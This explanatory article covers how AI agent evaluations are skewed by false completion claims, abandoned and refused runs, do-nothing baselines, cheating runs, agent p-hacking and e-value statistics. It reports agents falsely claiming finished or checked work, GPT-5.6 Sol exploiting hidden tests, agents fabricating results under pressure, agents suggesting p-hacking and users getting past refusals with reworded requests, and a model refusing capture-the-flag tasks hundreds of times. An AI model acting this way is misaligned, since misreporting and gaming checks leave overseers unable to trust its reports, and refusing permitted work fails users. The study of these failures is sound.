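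GPT-6 Astra initially scored zero at every stage because it wrapped its labels in a data format that the original scoring program couldn't read. The figures for the two newest models in the table come from a second analysis, which removed the wrapper.

### Error, training and intent

A false claim that the task is done inflates the score by the same amount whatever its cause, but the cause affects whether better training is likely to make such claims less common.

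Many false claims look like mistakes. An agent that runs a help command and concludes that the analysis worked has misjudged its evidence. In a subtler case, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step. In some runs, the model restated the step correctly and approved the proof, apparently because it recognised a familiar argument and didn't check the step as written. In those same runs, the model reported that it had checked the proof line by line.

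Agents may also wrongly report that a task is done because they don't look again. In Bai and colleagues' analysis, GPT-6 Astra made 92% of its false claims without another observation. The images it had already received often contained evidence of the failure, so better vision alone wouldn't fix the problem.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that training may encourage agents to claim falsely that a task is done. Graders, whether people or programs, may score a confident report higher than one that mentions a gap in the work. Or the training tasks may be so easy that agents always do the work they report, and therefore never learn in training to distinguish finishing a task from saying they have finished.

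The study doesn't test either explanation. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. To reduce such claims, OpenAI later included impossible tasks in training and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the long file reviews they didn't complete.

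False reports of completion also depend on how the situation is worded. In a separate test with scripted conversations, Wang and colleagues took away a tool that the model needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no closer to being finished. For some models, a report of completion may have meant only that the model had nothing left to do itself.

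None of these studies can show that an agent meant to deceive. A record can prove that a report is false, and even that the agent had seen evidence against it, but not why the agent wrote it. The definition of an overclaim excludes intent by design, and the agents in OverclaimBench were not told to hide anything.

Some of the errors suggest that agents exaggerate their success, but others don't fit that pattern. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, all nine unsupported final reports claimed completion. One came from Qwen3.6, which called its work validated one round after a judge had reported that none of the citations matched. All 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure were consistent with the record. If agents were merely careless, some should also have reported failure after succeeding, as ExecutionAgent seems to have done. GPT-6 Astra's reluctance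 to report completion in the telecom tasks is also hard to reconcile with a general habit of exaggerating.

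## Which runs are counted

An agent can change its success rate without claiming success. It may declare the task impossible, refuse it, hand the customer over to a human or stop working. The evaluator then has to decide how to count the run.

Suppose an agent starts 100 runs. It succeeds in 60, submits wrong work in 20 and abandons the other 20.

| Treatment of the abandoned runs | Calculation | Success rate |
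|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 60/80 | 75% |
| Count them as failures | 60/100 | 60% |
| Treat their outcomes as unknown | 60/100 to 80/100 | 60% to 80% |

A user gets working results from the agent 60% of the time. If the agent had kept going, its success rate would have been between 60%, if it failed all 20 abandoned tasks, and 80%, if it solved them all. More data won't narrow this range, because 1,000 runs with 200 abandoned would give the same limits.

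The 75% is the correct answer to the second question only if the agent would have solved 15 of the 20 abandoned tasks, the same share as in the runs it finished. That is unlikely if the agent tends to give up on tasks it finds hard.

### Why abandoned runs can't simply be dropped

Statisticians call an observation censored when it ends before they can see the outcome. The censoring is informative if the censored cases would have turned out differently from the rest.

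Let d be the share of runs that the agent abandons, r its success rate in the runs it finishes, and q the rate at which it would have succeeded in the abandoned runs. If every run had continued, the success rate would have been (1 − d)r + dq. Dropping the abandoned runs gives r, which is too high by

d × (r − q).

In the example, d is 0.2 and r is 0.75. If the agent would have solved a quarter of the abandoned tasks, the true rate is 65% and the excess is 10 percentage points. The reported rate is too low if the agent abandons tasks it would usually have solved, for instance because it refuses easy tasks that sound dangerous.

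Excluding abandoned runs from the count also rewards agents for quitting. An agent that attempts all 100 tasks and solves 60 has a success rate of 60%. Another agent that abandons 40 tasks and solves 50 of the remaining 60 will appear to succeed 83% of the time.

Clinical trials have the same problem when patients stop taking a drug. The patients who quit are often the ones it helped least or made sickest, so a trial that counted only those who finished the course would make the drug look too good. Under the intention-to-treat rule, researchers analyse all patients in the groups they were first assigned to, whether or not they took the treatment. The equivalent rule for agents is to divide the number of successes by the number of runs the evaluator started. Evaluators can often follow this rule more easily than clinical researchers can, because they can still score the work as the agent left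 it.

*CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate computers, uses a strict rule of this kind. Its agent failed 71 of 361 tasks, for a success rate of 80.3%. The failures include one run that the model provider's content filter cut off and another in which the benchmark's scoring program crashed. If both runs had succeeded, the rate would have been only slightly higher, at 80.9%.

Dropping every run that reached the step limit would matter more. A weaker agent in the same study reached the limit in 147 runs, and only 15 of those succeeded.

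### How often agents give up

The UK AI Security Institute reviewed the records of 6,390 runs, in which nine models dating from February 2024 to May 2025 each attempted each of 71 capture-the-flag challenges ten times. A run ended only when the model submitted the right flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens, so a model couldn't end a run by giving up. If it replied without calling a tool, the harness prompted it to continue.

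Some models stopped trying anyway. One of them, which UK AISI calls B4, refused the task in at least 30% of its runs. In those runs, 95% of its messages were variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually sent them through the tool for submitting flags, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 runs.

A success rate doesn't distinguish these refusals from ordinary failures. UK AISI's researchers noticed them while reading a sample of failed runs. A later check of run lengths showed that about 30% of B4's runs were around 800 messages long and consisted almost entirely of refusals. If refusals count as failures, the success rate correctly measures how often B4 solved the challenges in that harness, but it is only a lower limit on B4's hacking ability. That limit may be misleading in a safety evaluation, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals.

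UK AISI counted a challenge as solved if any of the ten runs succeeded. If B4 refused three runs on every challenge, it effectively had seven tries instead of ten. If it refused all ten runs on some challenges, it scored zero on those regardless of its ability.

Other models gave up only after trying for a while. They declared the task impossible, asked for help or wrote instructions for the user. UK AISI had a language model label the messages from ten unsolved tasks, and found such statements in 20% to 60% of the messages from three of the older models.

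The newest model from each of the two developers hardly ever made such statements in this sample. But a keyword search of the runs by one of these models, B5, found a standard refusal in 10% and a usage-policy warning in 31%. UK AISI says its estimates of how many runs these problems affected are rough.

### Credit for doing nothing

Giving up is sometimes correct. Some benchmarks include impossible tasks to test whether an agent recognizes them, but an agent that gives up on every task can earn credit for these without recognizing that they are impossible.

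In *τ-bench*, a customer may ask for a ticket change that the airline's rules forbid. The agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks were intentionally impossible. An agent that sends only empty replies therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. An agent that transferred every customer to a person without looking anything up should pass the same tasks.

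Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in WebArena, a test of web browsing, where a model judge accepted empty replies on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". They wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help developers find such flaws. One of its items is to compare results with suitable baselines, and an agent that does nothing is an easy one to run.

OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, gives explicit credit for giving up on infeasible tasks. As Xie, Zhang and colleagues explain in *OSWORLD*, an agent can end a run with an action called FAIL, which means it considers the task infeasible, and it gets full marks if it is right. Of the original 369 tasks, 30 were infeasible, so an agent that chose FAIL immediately on every task would score 8.1%. In the paper's original tests, 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input format scored less than that.

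The credit also gives an agent a reason to choose FAIL whenever it gets stuck. Suppose an agent solves half of the feasible tasks and chooses FAIL on everything else. It will score about 54%, while an equally skilled agent that never chooses FAIL will score about 46%. The first agent scores about eight points higher even though it can't tell an impossible task from a hard one.

### What the repairs changed

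Researchers have repaired both benchmarks, but mostly to fix other errors. The *τ-bench* family's maintainers have made more than 75 fixes, such as removing incorrect expected actions and constraints that accidentally made tasks impossible. These fixes alone don't stop an agent from passing a deliberately impossible task by doing nothing.

Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. It excludes the other 24 for errors such as wrong answer keys and travel dates in the past, not because an agent could pass them by doing nothing.

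XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes repairs to more than 300 problems in OSWorld. Some tasks marked as infeasible had solutions, such as using an extension to change a code editor's background. The old scoring would have marked an agent that found such a solution as failing.

Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark after these repairs and found that about 8% of tasks were still impossible by design, and that models were supposed to say so. *CURA* counts 27 such tasks out of 361, so an agent that always chose FAIL would now score 7.5%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists a far higher leading score of 90.2% for August 2026, but a gap of a few points between two leading agents could still come entirely from how readily they choose FAIL.

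Tasks that become impossible by accident make success rates too low. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, which lowered one agent's measured success rate there by 28 percentage points. An agent that correctly reported such a task as impossible would have scored zero on it.

### Recognising an impossible task

An evaluator can tell good judgement from giving up by reporting results on possible and impossible tasks separately. The *CURA* system, for example, checks whether each OSWorld task is possible before starting it. The check rejected 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones, whereas an agent that simply quit often would have rejected some possible tasks too.

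*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) combines possible and impossible tasks in a single score. An agent gets credit only for completing a possible task or stopping on an impossible one. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score among single agents on four benchmarks, at 61.2%. An agent that stopped on every task would get a score equal to the share of impossible tasks, so readers need to know that share too.

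A stricter test gives the agent both a blocked task and a version it can complete. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, creates the second version by supplying whatever was missing, such as permission to make a change. An agent that always stops will fail the second version, but failing it doesn't show whether an agent was too cautious or lacked the skill. The benchmark also fixes which tasks are possible before testing any agent, so an evaluator can't excuse a failure by reclassifying the task as impossible afterwards.

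*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) additionally expects the agent to identify what makes the task impossible. An empty reply would not meet that standard.

### When a run breaks the rules

Evaluators also disagree about how to count runs in which the agent cheats. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, had to decide how to count them when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

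METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

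| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating runs as failures. This keeps every run in the data and gives no credit for breaking the rules, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting those runs as successes treats finding a hidden answer as the same skill as doing the work.

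Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been informative. The missing runs were therefore not a random sample, and the remaining runs provide little evidence about long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the test suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so a few runs can change the estimate substantially.

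METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also notes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced fewer disputed runs.

### Stopping runs that look hopeless

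An agent that gives up at the right time can save money. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *BAGEN* whether models can predict their own failures. They recorded complete runs by five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, SWE-bench and a simulated warehouse business. They then replayed each run up to successive points and asked the same model whether it could still finish within its budget. The model had to estimate how much more it would need or answer "impossible".

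Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run at the first "impossible" would have cut the tokens used on failed runs by 28% to 64% and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 58% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 55% | 3.3% |
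| Qwen3 235B | 38.8% | 46% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 37% | 2.2% |

The last column is the share of checks during successful runs at which the model wrongly answered "impossible". This differs from the share of successful runs that the rule would have stopped, because a long run includes many checks and one false alarm would end it.

The models usually overestimated their chances of success. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted that success was possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The savings were largest for the warehouse task and SWE-bench, and close to zero for the search task, where most runs ended before the model could predict failure. The researchers made half of the warehouse targets unreachable, so the average savings may not apply to other tasks.

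These figures come from replayed records. In a live run, each check would use some of the budget, and asking an agent whether its task is hopeless might change what it does next.

The reported success rate depends on how the evaluator counts the stopped runs. Suppose 60 of 100 runs would succeed, and the rule stops 20 of the 40 that would fail and three that would succeed. If the evaluator counts the stopped runs as failures, the success rate falls to 57%. If the evaluator drops them, 57 of the remaining 77 runs succeed and the rate rises to 74%, although the agent has solved three fewer tasks.

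## What p-hacking research shows about people and agents

Scientists can influence their results in much the same ways that agents can influence an evaluation. They decide when to stop collecting data, which observations to leave out and which result to report. P-hacking means making these choices after seeing how the results look, until one of them seems statistically significant. Researchers have measured its effects on human science, and several studies from 2026 put AI agents in the scientist's role.

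### One look and many looks

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Suppose a self-described psychic calls nine out of ten coin tosses correctly. A person who was only guessing would get at least nine right, or at least nine wrong, about 2.1% of the time, so the p-value is 0.021. Many fields call a result statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. A single test at this threshold has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that it finds an effect 5% of the time when there is none.

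The 5% false positive rate applies only if the researcher tests once. Suppose a researcher tests after 50 participants, stops if the result is significant, and otherwise adds 50 more and tests again. When there is no effect, the first test gives a false positive in 5% of experiments, and the second gives one in some of the others, for a total of about 8%. The total would be 9.75% if the two tests used separate data, but it is lower because the second test reuses the first 50 participants.

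Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how the false-positive rate grows with further looks at the data. The table gives their results for normally distributed data that arrive in equal batches, with the researcher stopping at the first significant result.

| Number of looks | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
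| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Each extra look at the data raises the false-positive rate by less than the one before, because it adds less new information to what the researcher has already tested. But the rate keeps rising, and a researcher who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually find a significant result in pure noise.

### Adding data and other freedoms

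Few psychologists test their data 1,000 times. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) estimated the effect of more ordinary choices on the false-positive rate. They simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect and 20 participants per group, in which an imaginary researcher could make one or more of four such choices and report any significant result.

| What the researcher may do | False positive rate |
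|---|---|
| A: use either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| B: add 10 participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| C: adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| D: run three conditions and leave one out | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Of the four freedoms, adding data after one look raises the false-positive rate least, but looking more often raises it further. Someone who starts with 10 participants per group and tests after each further pair, up to 50 per group, gets a false positive 22% of the time. Combining freedoms produces the largest increases in the table, because each one multiplies the number of analyses that could produce a significant result.

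Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show how absurd the results can be. Without falsifying any data, they found that students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who listened to another song (p = 0.040). They had adjusted for the age of each student's father, dropped a third song from the analysis and tested the data after every batch of about ten students.

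### Trials that stop early

A success rate is an estimate rather than a yes-or-no verdict, so evidence about how stopping affects estimates is more relevant to agents than evidence about false positive rates. Much of the evidence about estimates comes from clinical trials, which sometimes stop early because a treatment already looks beneficial.

Bassler and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but weren't stopped early. They measured effects as relative risks, where 0.8 means that the treatment cuts the risk of a bad outcome by 20%. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. So if the others showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would show a reduction of about 43%.

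The gap was widest in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks. It didn't depend on whether the trial had a formal statistical stopping rule. Such a rule can hold the false positive rate at 5% and still leave the estimate too high when the trial stops, because a trial is most likely to reach the stopping threshold when chance has made the treatment look better than it is.

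In a letter, *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, Goodman, Berry and Wittes (2010) objected to the comparison because trials that run to the end are also a selected group, which excludes the trials with the most favourable early results. With the fair coin that gets at most two tries and stops at the first success, runs that stop after one try have a success rate of 100%, and the rest average 25%. The first group overstates the coin's true rate by 50 points, but the gap between the groups is 75 points. Bassler and colleagues' ratio may exaggerate the bias in the same way, although only slightly if few trials on a question could have stopped early. The objection concerns only the size of the bias, since trials that stop on a lucky streak still overstate the benefit on average.

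### Agents that look for a compelling finding

An agent that analyses data can run hundreds of tests in the time a person needs for one. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how often this leads to false findings. They simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured after six and 12 months. In the prompt, they told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" for its next study, invited it to compare outcomes, follow-up points and groups of participants, and asked it to discuss the exploratory nature of the result.

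The table shows how often the finding the agent chose to lead with was significant. The third column gives the median number of tests the agents said they ran, counting only reports that led with a significant finding. The last column leaves out reports in which the agent admitted in the opening lines that the finding failed, for instance because it was consistent with chance.

| Agent | Significant lead | Tests stated | Significant lead without that admission |
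|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 90 | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% | 312 | about 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | about 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | about 25% |

Eighteen independent tests would produce at least one false positive in about 60% of datasets, so an agent has to search further, for instance among subgroups, to reach 98%. But the amount of searching doesn't explain the differences between agents, which depend more on how they use their results. GPT-6 Luna reported the fewest tests and had the most false positives.

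The request was partly responsible, because an agent told to explore and pick something compelling is doing what the user asked when it leads with the smallest p-value. The two Claude models usually warned in their opening lines that the finding didn't hold up. A reader who sees that warning is much less likely to be misled than one who copies the p-value into a table, but the agents never returned a corrected p-value as their headline result.

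The agents did try to correct for their searches elsewhere in their reports. A standard method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. It assumes that the researcher fixed the list of tests before seeing the data, but the agents counted the tests they ran. In one analysis of real data, GPT-6.1 Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave it 200 versions of the same data with the treatment labels shuffled, it counted anywhere from 12 to 1,252 tests, so the size of the correction depended partly on the data it saw.

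### Running the agent again to correct its p-value

An evaluator can return an agent to its state before it saw the data and test what it would have done with a different sample, which is impossible with a human researcher. Gunsilius and colleagues use this method to estimate how far an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result.

First, the agent saves its final analysis as a program. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run the program on each, which takes almost no compute. They sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at least as small as the one the agent reported, and unfavourable ones. Then they restart the agent with the original prompt on some subsamples from each group and record how often it chooses the same analysis.

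Let p be the reported p-value, a₁ the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent makes the same choice, and a₀ the share of unfavourable ones. Then

corrected p = p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀).

If there is no effect, a fixed analysis gives a p-value of p or less with probability p. The formula gives the probability of such a result among only the datasets on which the agent would have chosen that analysis. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same. If the agent never chooses the analysis when its result looks unfavourable, a₀ is zero and the corrected p-value is 1.

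Gunsilius and colleagues applied this to a famous dataset on fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, collected before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. They asked GPT-6 Luna to lead with the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. It reported that the increase had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.025. In about 3,000 replays, it chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. The formula gives a corrected p-value of 0.043. Because the number of replays was limited, the true corrected value could be somewhat higher. Its upper limit is 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

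The correction was much larger on the simulated trials with no effect, where GPT-6 Luna almost never chose its original analysis unless that analysis looked favourable. With 640 replays per finding, the share of significant results fell from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three published studies, in which the researchers had replaced the real treatment with a meaningless one, the share fell from 97% to 5.9%. These tests used only GPT-6 Luna, so they don't show that the correction would work as well for the other three agents.

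The correction also misses some real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave the imaginary programme a modest effect on employment, a test chosen in advance detected it in 79% of datasets, while the agent's corrected findings were significant in 50%. With a larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%. The agent's rate is lower partly because it sometimes leads with an outcome that the programme didn't affect.

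The method assumes that the agent chooses in a similar way on a subsample and on the full data, and that it chooses the same analysis often enough to measure. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials, no replay chose the original analysis, so the method couldn't estimate a correction and treated the finding as not significant. The method also assumes that the agent describes its own analysis accurately, which Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". Agents that claim to have read files they never opened may not deserve that trust, and the researchers recommend that a stronger model check a weaker model's descriptions.

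The researcher can also p-hack. The correction treats the prompt as fixed before anyone looks at the data. A researcher who runs the agent ten times and keeps the best report, or rewrites the prompt after a disappointing result, adds selection that the replays don't measure. A researcher could also keep adding replays until the corrected p-value looks good, which is another form of optional stopping. Gunsilius and colleagues suggest anytime-valid methods for that case.

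### When the user wants a particular answer

Users can ask for a compelling finding without specifying what it should be, but they often have a preferred answer, and a biased agent might search for it. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested this with the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 human research teams had already studied using the same data. Human teams with different prior views on immigration had tended to use different methods and reach different conclusions.

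Claude Code and Codex each ran the analysis 20 times. When the prompt gave the agents the outlook of a researcher opposed to immigration, they changed many of their methods, but their estimates and verdicts did not shift toward that view.

A separate instruction told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates stayed about the same, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, rather than adopting a weaker one. The instruction didn't have this effect on Codex.

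With neutral instructions, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, about a fifth of them negative and significant. A typical run therefore contained around ten results that someone could selectively report as support for the hypothesis. An evaluator who compared only the estimates would have missed the change.

Gunsilius and colleagues also found that recent agents resist the influence of an assigned political view. They repeated an experiment in which Miao and colleagues assigned agents views for or against immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and nine of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant results that fitted their assigned view. No agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna did so.

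An agent can disregard a client's politics and still favour statistically strong results. In another test, a supposed pro-immigration group asked GPT-6 Luna for the most compelling finding for a policy meeting. The agent tried six measures of support for welfare and led with the one that had "the clearest negative estimate", which went against the client's position. In the replays, it was 2.4 times as likely to choose this analysis when the result looked at least as strong. Correcting for this raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

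Whether an agent p-hacks also depends on how the user words the request. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result in 97% of its replays on the minimum-wage data. In one run, it explained that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It chose the same analysis equally often whether or not the result looked favourable, so its p-value needed no correction. But when the prompt didn't ask for the most compelling result, the same model led with a significant result on 74% of the datasets with no effect.

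Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* how users at Meta get around such reluctance. Their agent helps staff interpret experiments that compare two versions of a product. In several sessions, it recommended p-hacking techniques, such as removing days with unfavourable results. One user asked whether there was any seven-day period in which the new version was significantly better. Another found that the result became significant without a certain date and asked the agent for valid reasons to remove that date.

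According to Daley and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) showed that asking for a justification instead of a trick can get past a coding agent's refusal to p-hack. An agent's refusal of an explicit request is therefore poor evidence of what it will do when the same search looks like careful analysis. Meta now audits completed sessions for such searches, including cases where someone extends an experiment after seeing its results. The paper gives no figures on how common they are.

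Pressure for a particular answer can also lead an agent to invent one. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), two agents correctly judged that they couldn't complete an analysis with the materials they had. When the prompt pushed them to confirm the published result, they abandoned this judgement and made up plausible output, filling the gaps with numbers from the original paper. This is closer to the false claims of success in customer service than to p-hacking, because the agents didn't find the result by searching through analyses.

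### From p-values to success rates

An agent that analyses data sees the p-value after every test, so it can stop when it gets a favourable result. A coding agent can do the same if it is told whether each attempt is correct, but not if it gets only one submission and can't see the hidden tests.

Evaluators of AI agents can also report results selectively, like a researcher who tries four outcomes and publishes one. They may credit the best of several submissions, drop the runs that reached the step limit, or try several prompts, harnesses or sets of tasks and publish the best score. Psychologists call the free choices in how to design and analyse a study "researcher degrees of freedom". *questionable practices ml* uses this idea to explain how reported machine-learning performance can be partly spurious, but it doesn't estimate how common such problems are.

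False positive rates from p-hacking research don't measure how much an agent's success rate is inflated. A 60.7% false positive rate means that a researcher with four freedoms can usually find an effect that isn't there, not that an agent's success rate is 60% too high or that 60% of its successes are false. A success rate has no threshold to cross, so its inflation is the number of percentage points that stopping or selection adds. The results on false positives apply directly only when an evaluator makes a yes-or-no claim, such as that a new agent is significantly better than an old one.

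Evaluators also have remedies that most scientists lack. The harness can log every submission and every test, whereas a reader of a psychology paper has to take the researcher's word for what else they tried. Replaying an agent to correct a p-value is worthwhile mainly because the data are scarce, since nobody can go back to 1992 and survey the same restaurants again. An evaluator who suspects that a success rate is partly due to luck can usually run the agent again on the same tasks, with the rules fixed in advance, and report the new rate.

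Fresh runs do not remove every kind of selection, because an evaluator may have tuned the prompt to suit a particular model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, studied this problem in research that uses language models to label data. They proposed that researchers publish their full procedure in advance and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, since they can't have tuned the procedure for that model. They tested 11 ways of prompting 20 models on two tasks with known answers. When a prompt produced a false finding with one model, it did not produce one with the next model 73.9% of the time on one task and 72.7% on the other.

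The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Models judged which of two days' meals had fewer calories, for 100 pairs of days, and a false finding meant choosing the second day at least 53% of the time. A model that guessed at random would reach that threshold in about 31% of tests, so a false finding due to luck alone would disappear with the next model about 69% of the time. The first task has less of this problem because models had to identify AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020, and presumably none of those were AI-written.

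## Statistics that stay valid whenever one stops

Unlike ordinary significance tests, some statistical tests keep their false positive rate no matter how often someone checks the results or why they stop. The easiest way to build such a test is as a series of bets.

### Betting against a claim

Suppose a sceptic claims that an agent succeeds in at most half of its runs. An evaluator who doubts this starts with £1 and, before each run, bets half of their current money on a success at even odds. A success multiplies the money by 1.5, and a failure halves it.

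If the next run succeeds with probability p, the average multiplier is

1.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + p.

If the sceptic is right, p is at most 0.5 and the average multiplier is at most 1. The evaluator's money therefore can't grow on average from one run to the next, and its average never exceeds the original £1. This holds even if the runs aren't independent, as long as the chance of success in each run is at most one half given everything that happened before it.

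An evaluator who gets rich by betting against the sceptic therefore has evidence that the sceptic is wrong. Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, limits how often this happens by luck. If W₁, W₂, … is the money after each run, and the sceptic is right, then for any target λ of at least 1,

P(Wₙ ≥ λ for some n) ≤ 1/λ.

To prove this, suppose the evaluator stops on reaching £λ or after n runs, whichever comes first. Because the number of runs is limited, the optional stopping theorem implies that the average amount when the evaluator stops is still at most £1. The amount is never negative, and it is at least £λ whenever the evaluator reaches the target. The average is therefore at least £λ times the probability of reaching the target within n runs, so that probability is at most 1/λ. This is true for every n, so it is also true without a limit on runs.

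Van Meer and Koning (2025) write in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* that in a series of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling one's money is at most 50%.

For an error rate of 5%, the target is £20. After 11 successes and 2 failures, the evaluator has

1.5¹¹ × 0.5² ≈ £21.6

and can reject the sceptic's claim. It doesn't matter whether the evaluator planned 13 runs, stopped because the money had passed £20, or ran out of budget. If the claim were true, the chance of ever reaching £20 would be at most 5%, even for someone who checked after every run and never gave up.

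A test that allows stopping at any time requires stronger evidence. An evaluator who fixed the number of runs at 13 and checked the results once, at the end, would need only 10 successes for a p-value below 0.05, while the bet requires 11. With eight runs, the fixed design requires seven successes and the bet requires eight.

Two more failures would reduce the evaluator's money from £21.6 to £5.4. The rejection would still be valid, because Ville's inequality covers the highest amount the evaluator ever reaches, but the evidence against the claim would be weaker.

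### E-values

The evaluator's money is an example of an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis under test is true. Large e-values are evidence against the hypothesis, as small p-values are. A sequence of these statistics is an e-process if its value when the researcher stops is still an e-value, whatever stopping rule the researcher uses.

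An e-value can be a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A success is 1.5 times as probable for an agent with a 75% success rate as for one with a 50% rate (0.75/0.5), and a failure is half as probable (0.25/0.5). Staking half of one's money on a success at even odds multiplies the money by these same factors, so it is equivalent to comparing those two success rates.

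Ramdas and Wang show why this is useful when nobody knows how the data were collected. Suppose a scientist finds a record of eight coin tosses: two heads, a tail, then five heads. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value is the chance of at least seven heads, which is 0.035. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, the p-value is the chance of such a streak within eight tosses, which is 0.078. The result is significant at the 0.05 level only under the first plan, and the person who tossed the coin may never have had a plan. The bet gives 1.5⁷ × 0.5, or about 8.5, in both cases.

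An e-value of 8.5 is weaker evidence than it may seem to someone used to p-values, because one can't treat a p-value of 0.035 as a 29-fold win. Ramdas and Wang compare a p-value to a bet chosen in hindsight. A bookmaker might offer many £1 contracts, each of which pays £1/r if the p-value turns out to be r or less. The contract with r = 0.035 would have paid about £29, but only someone who knew the result would have known to pick it. An e-value is the payout of a bet chosen beforehand.

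E-values are also easy to combine. Two teams can multiply their e-values even if the second team ran its follow-up only because the first team's result was promising. A researcher can also average several e-values from the same data, as long as the weights don't depend on the results.

None of this protects against missing data. Ramdas and Wang point out that e-values fail if someone removes the first few tails or reports only the best of several batches. The same applies to an evaluator who drops failed runs before calculating the e-value.

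### How much to stake

The evaluator can stake any fraction of the money and change the fraction from run to run, as long as they set each stake before they know the result. The false positive rate stays at or below 5% whatever stakes they choose, but the choice affects how quickly they can reject a false claim.

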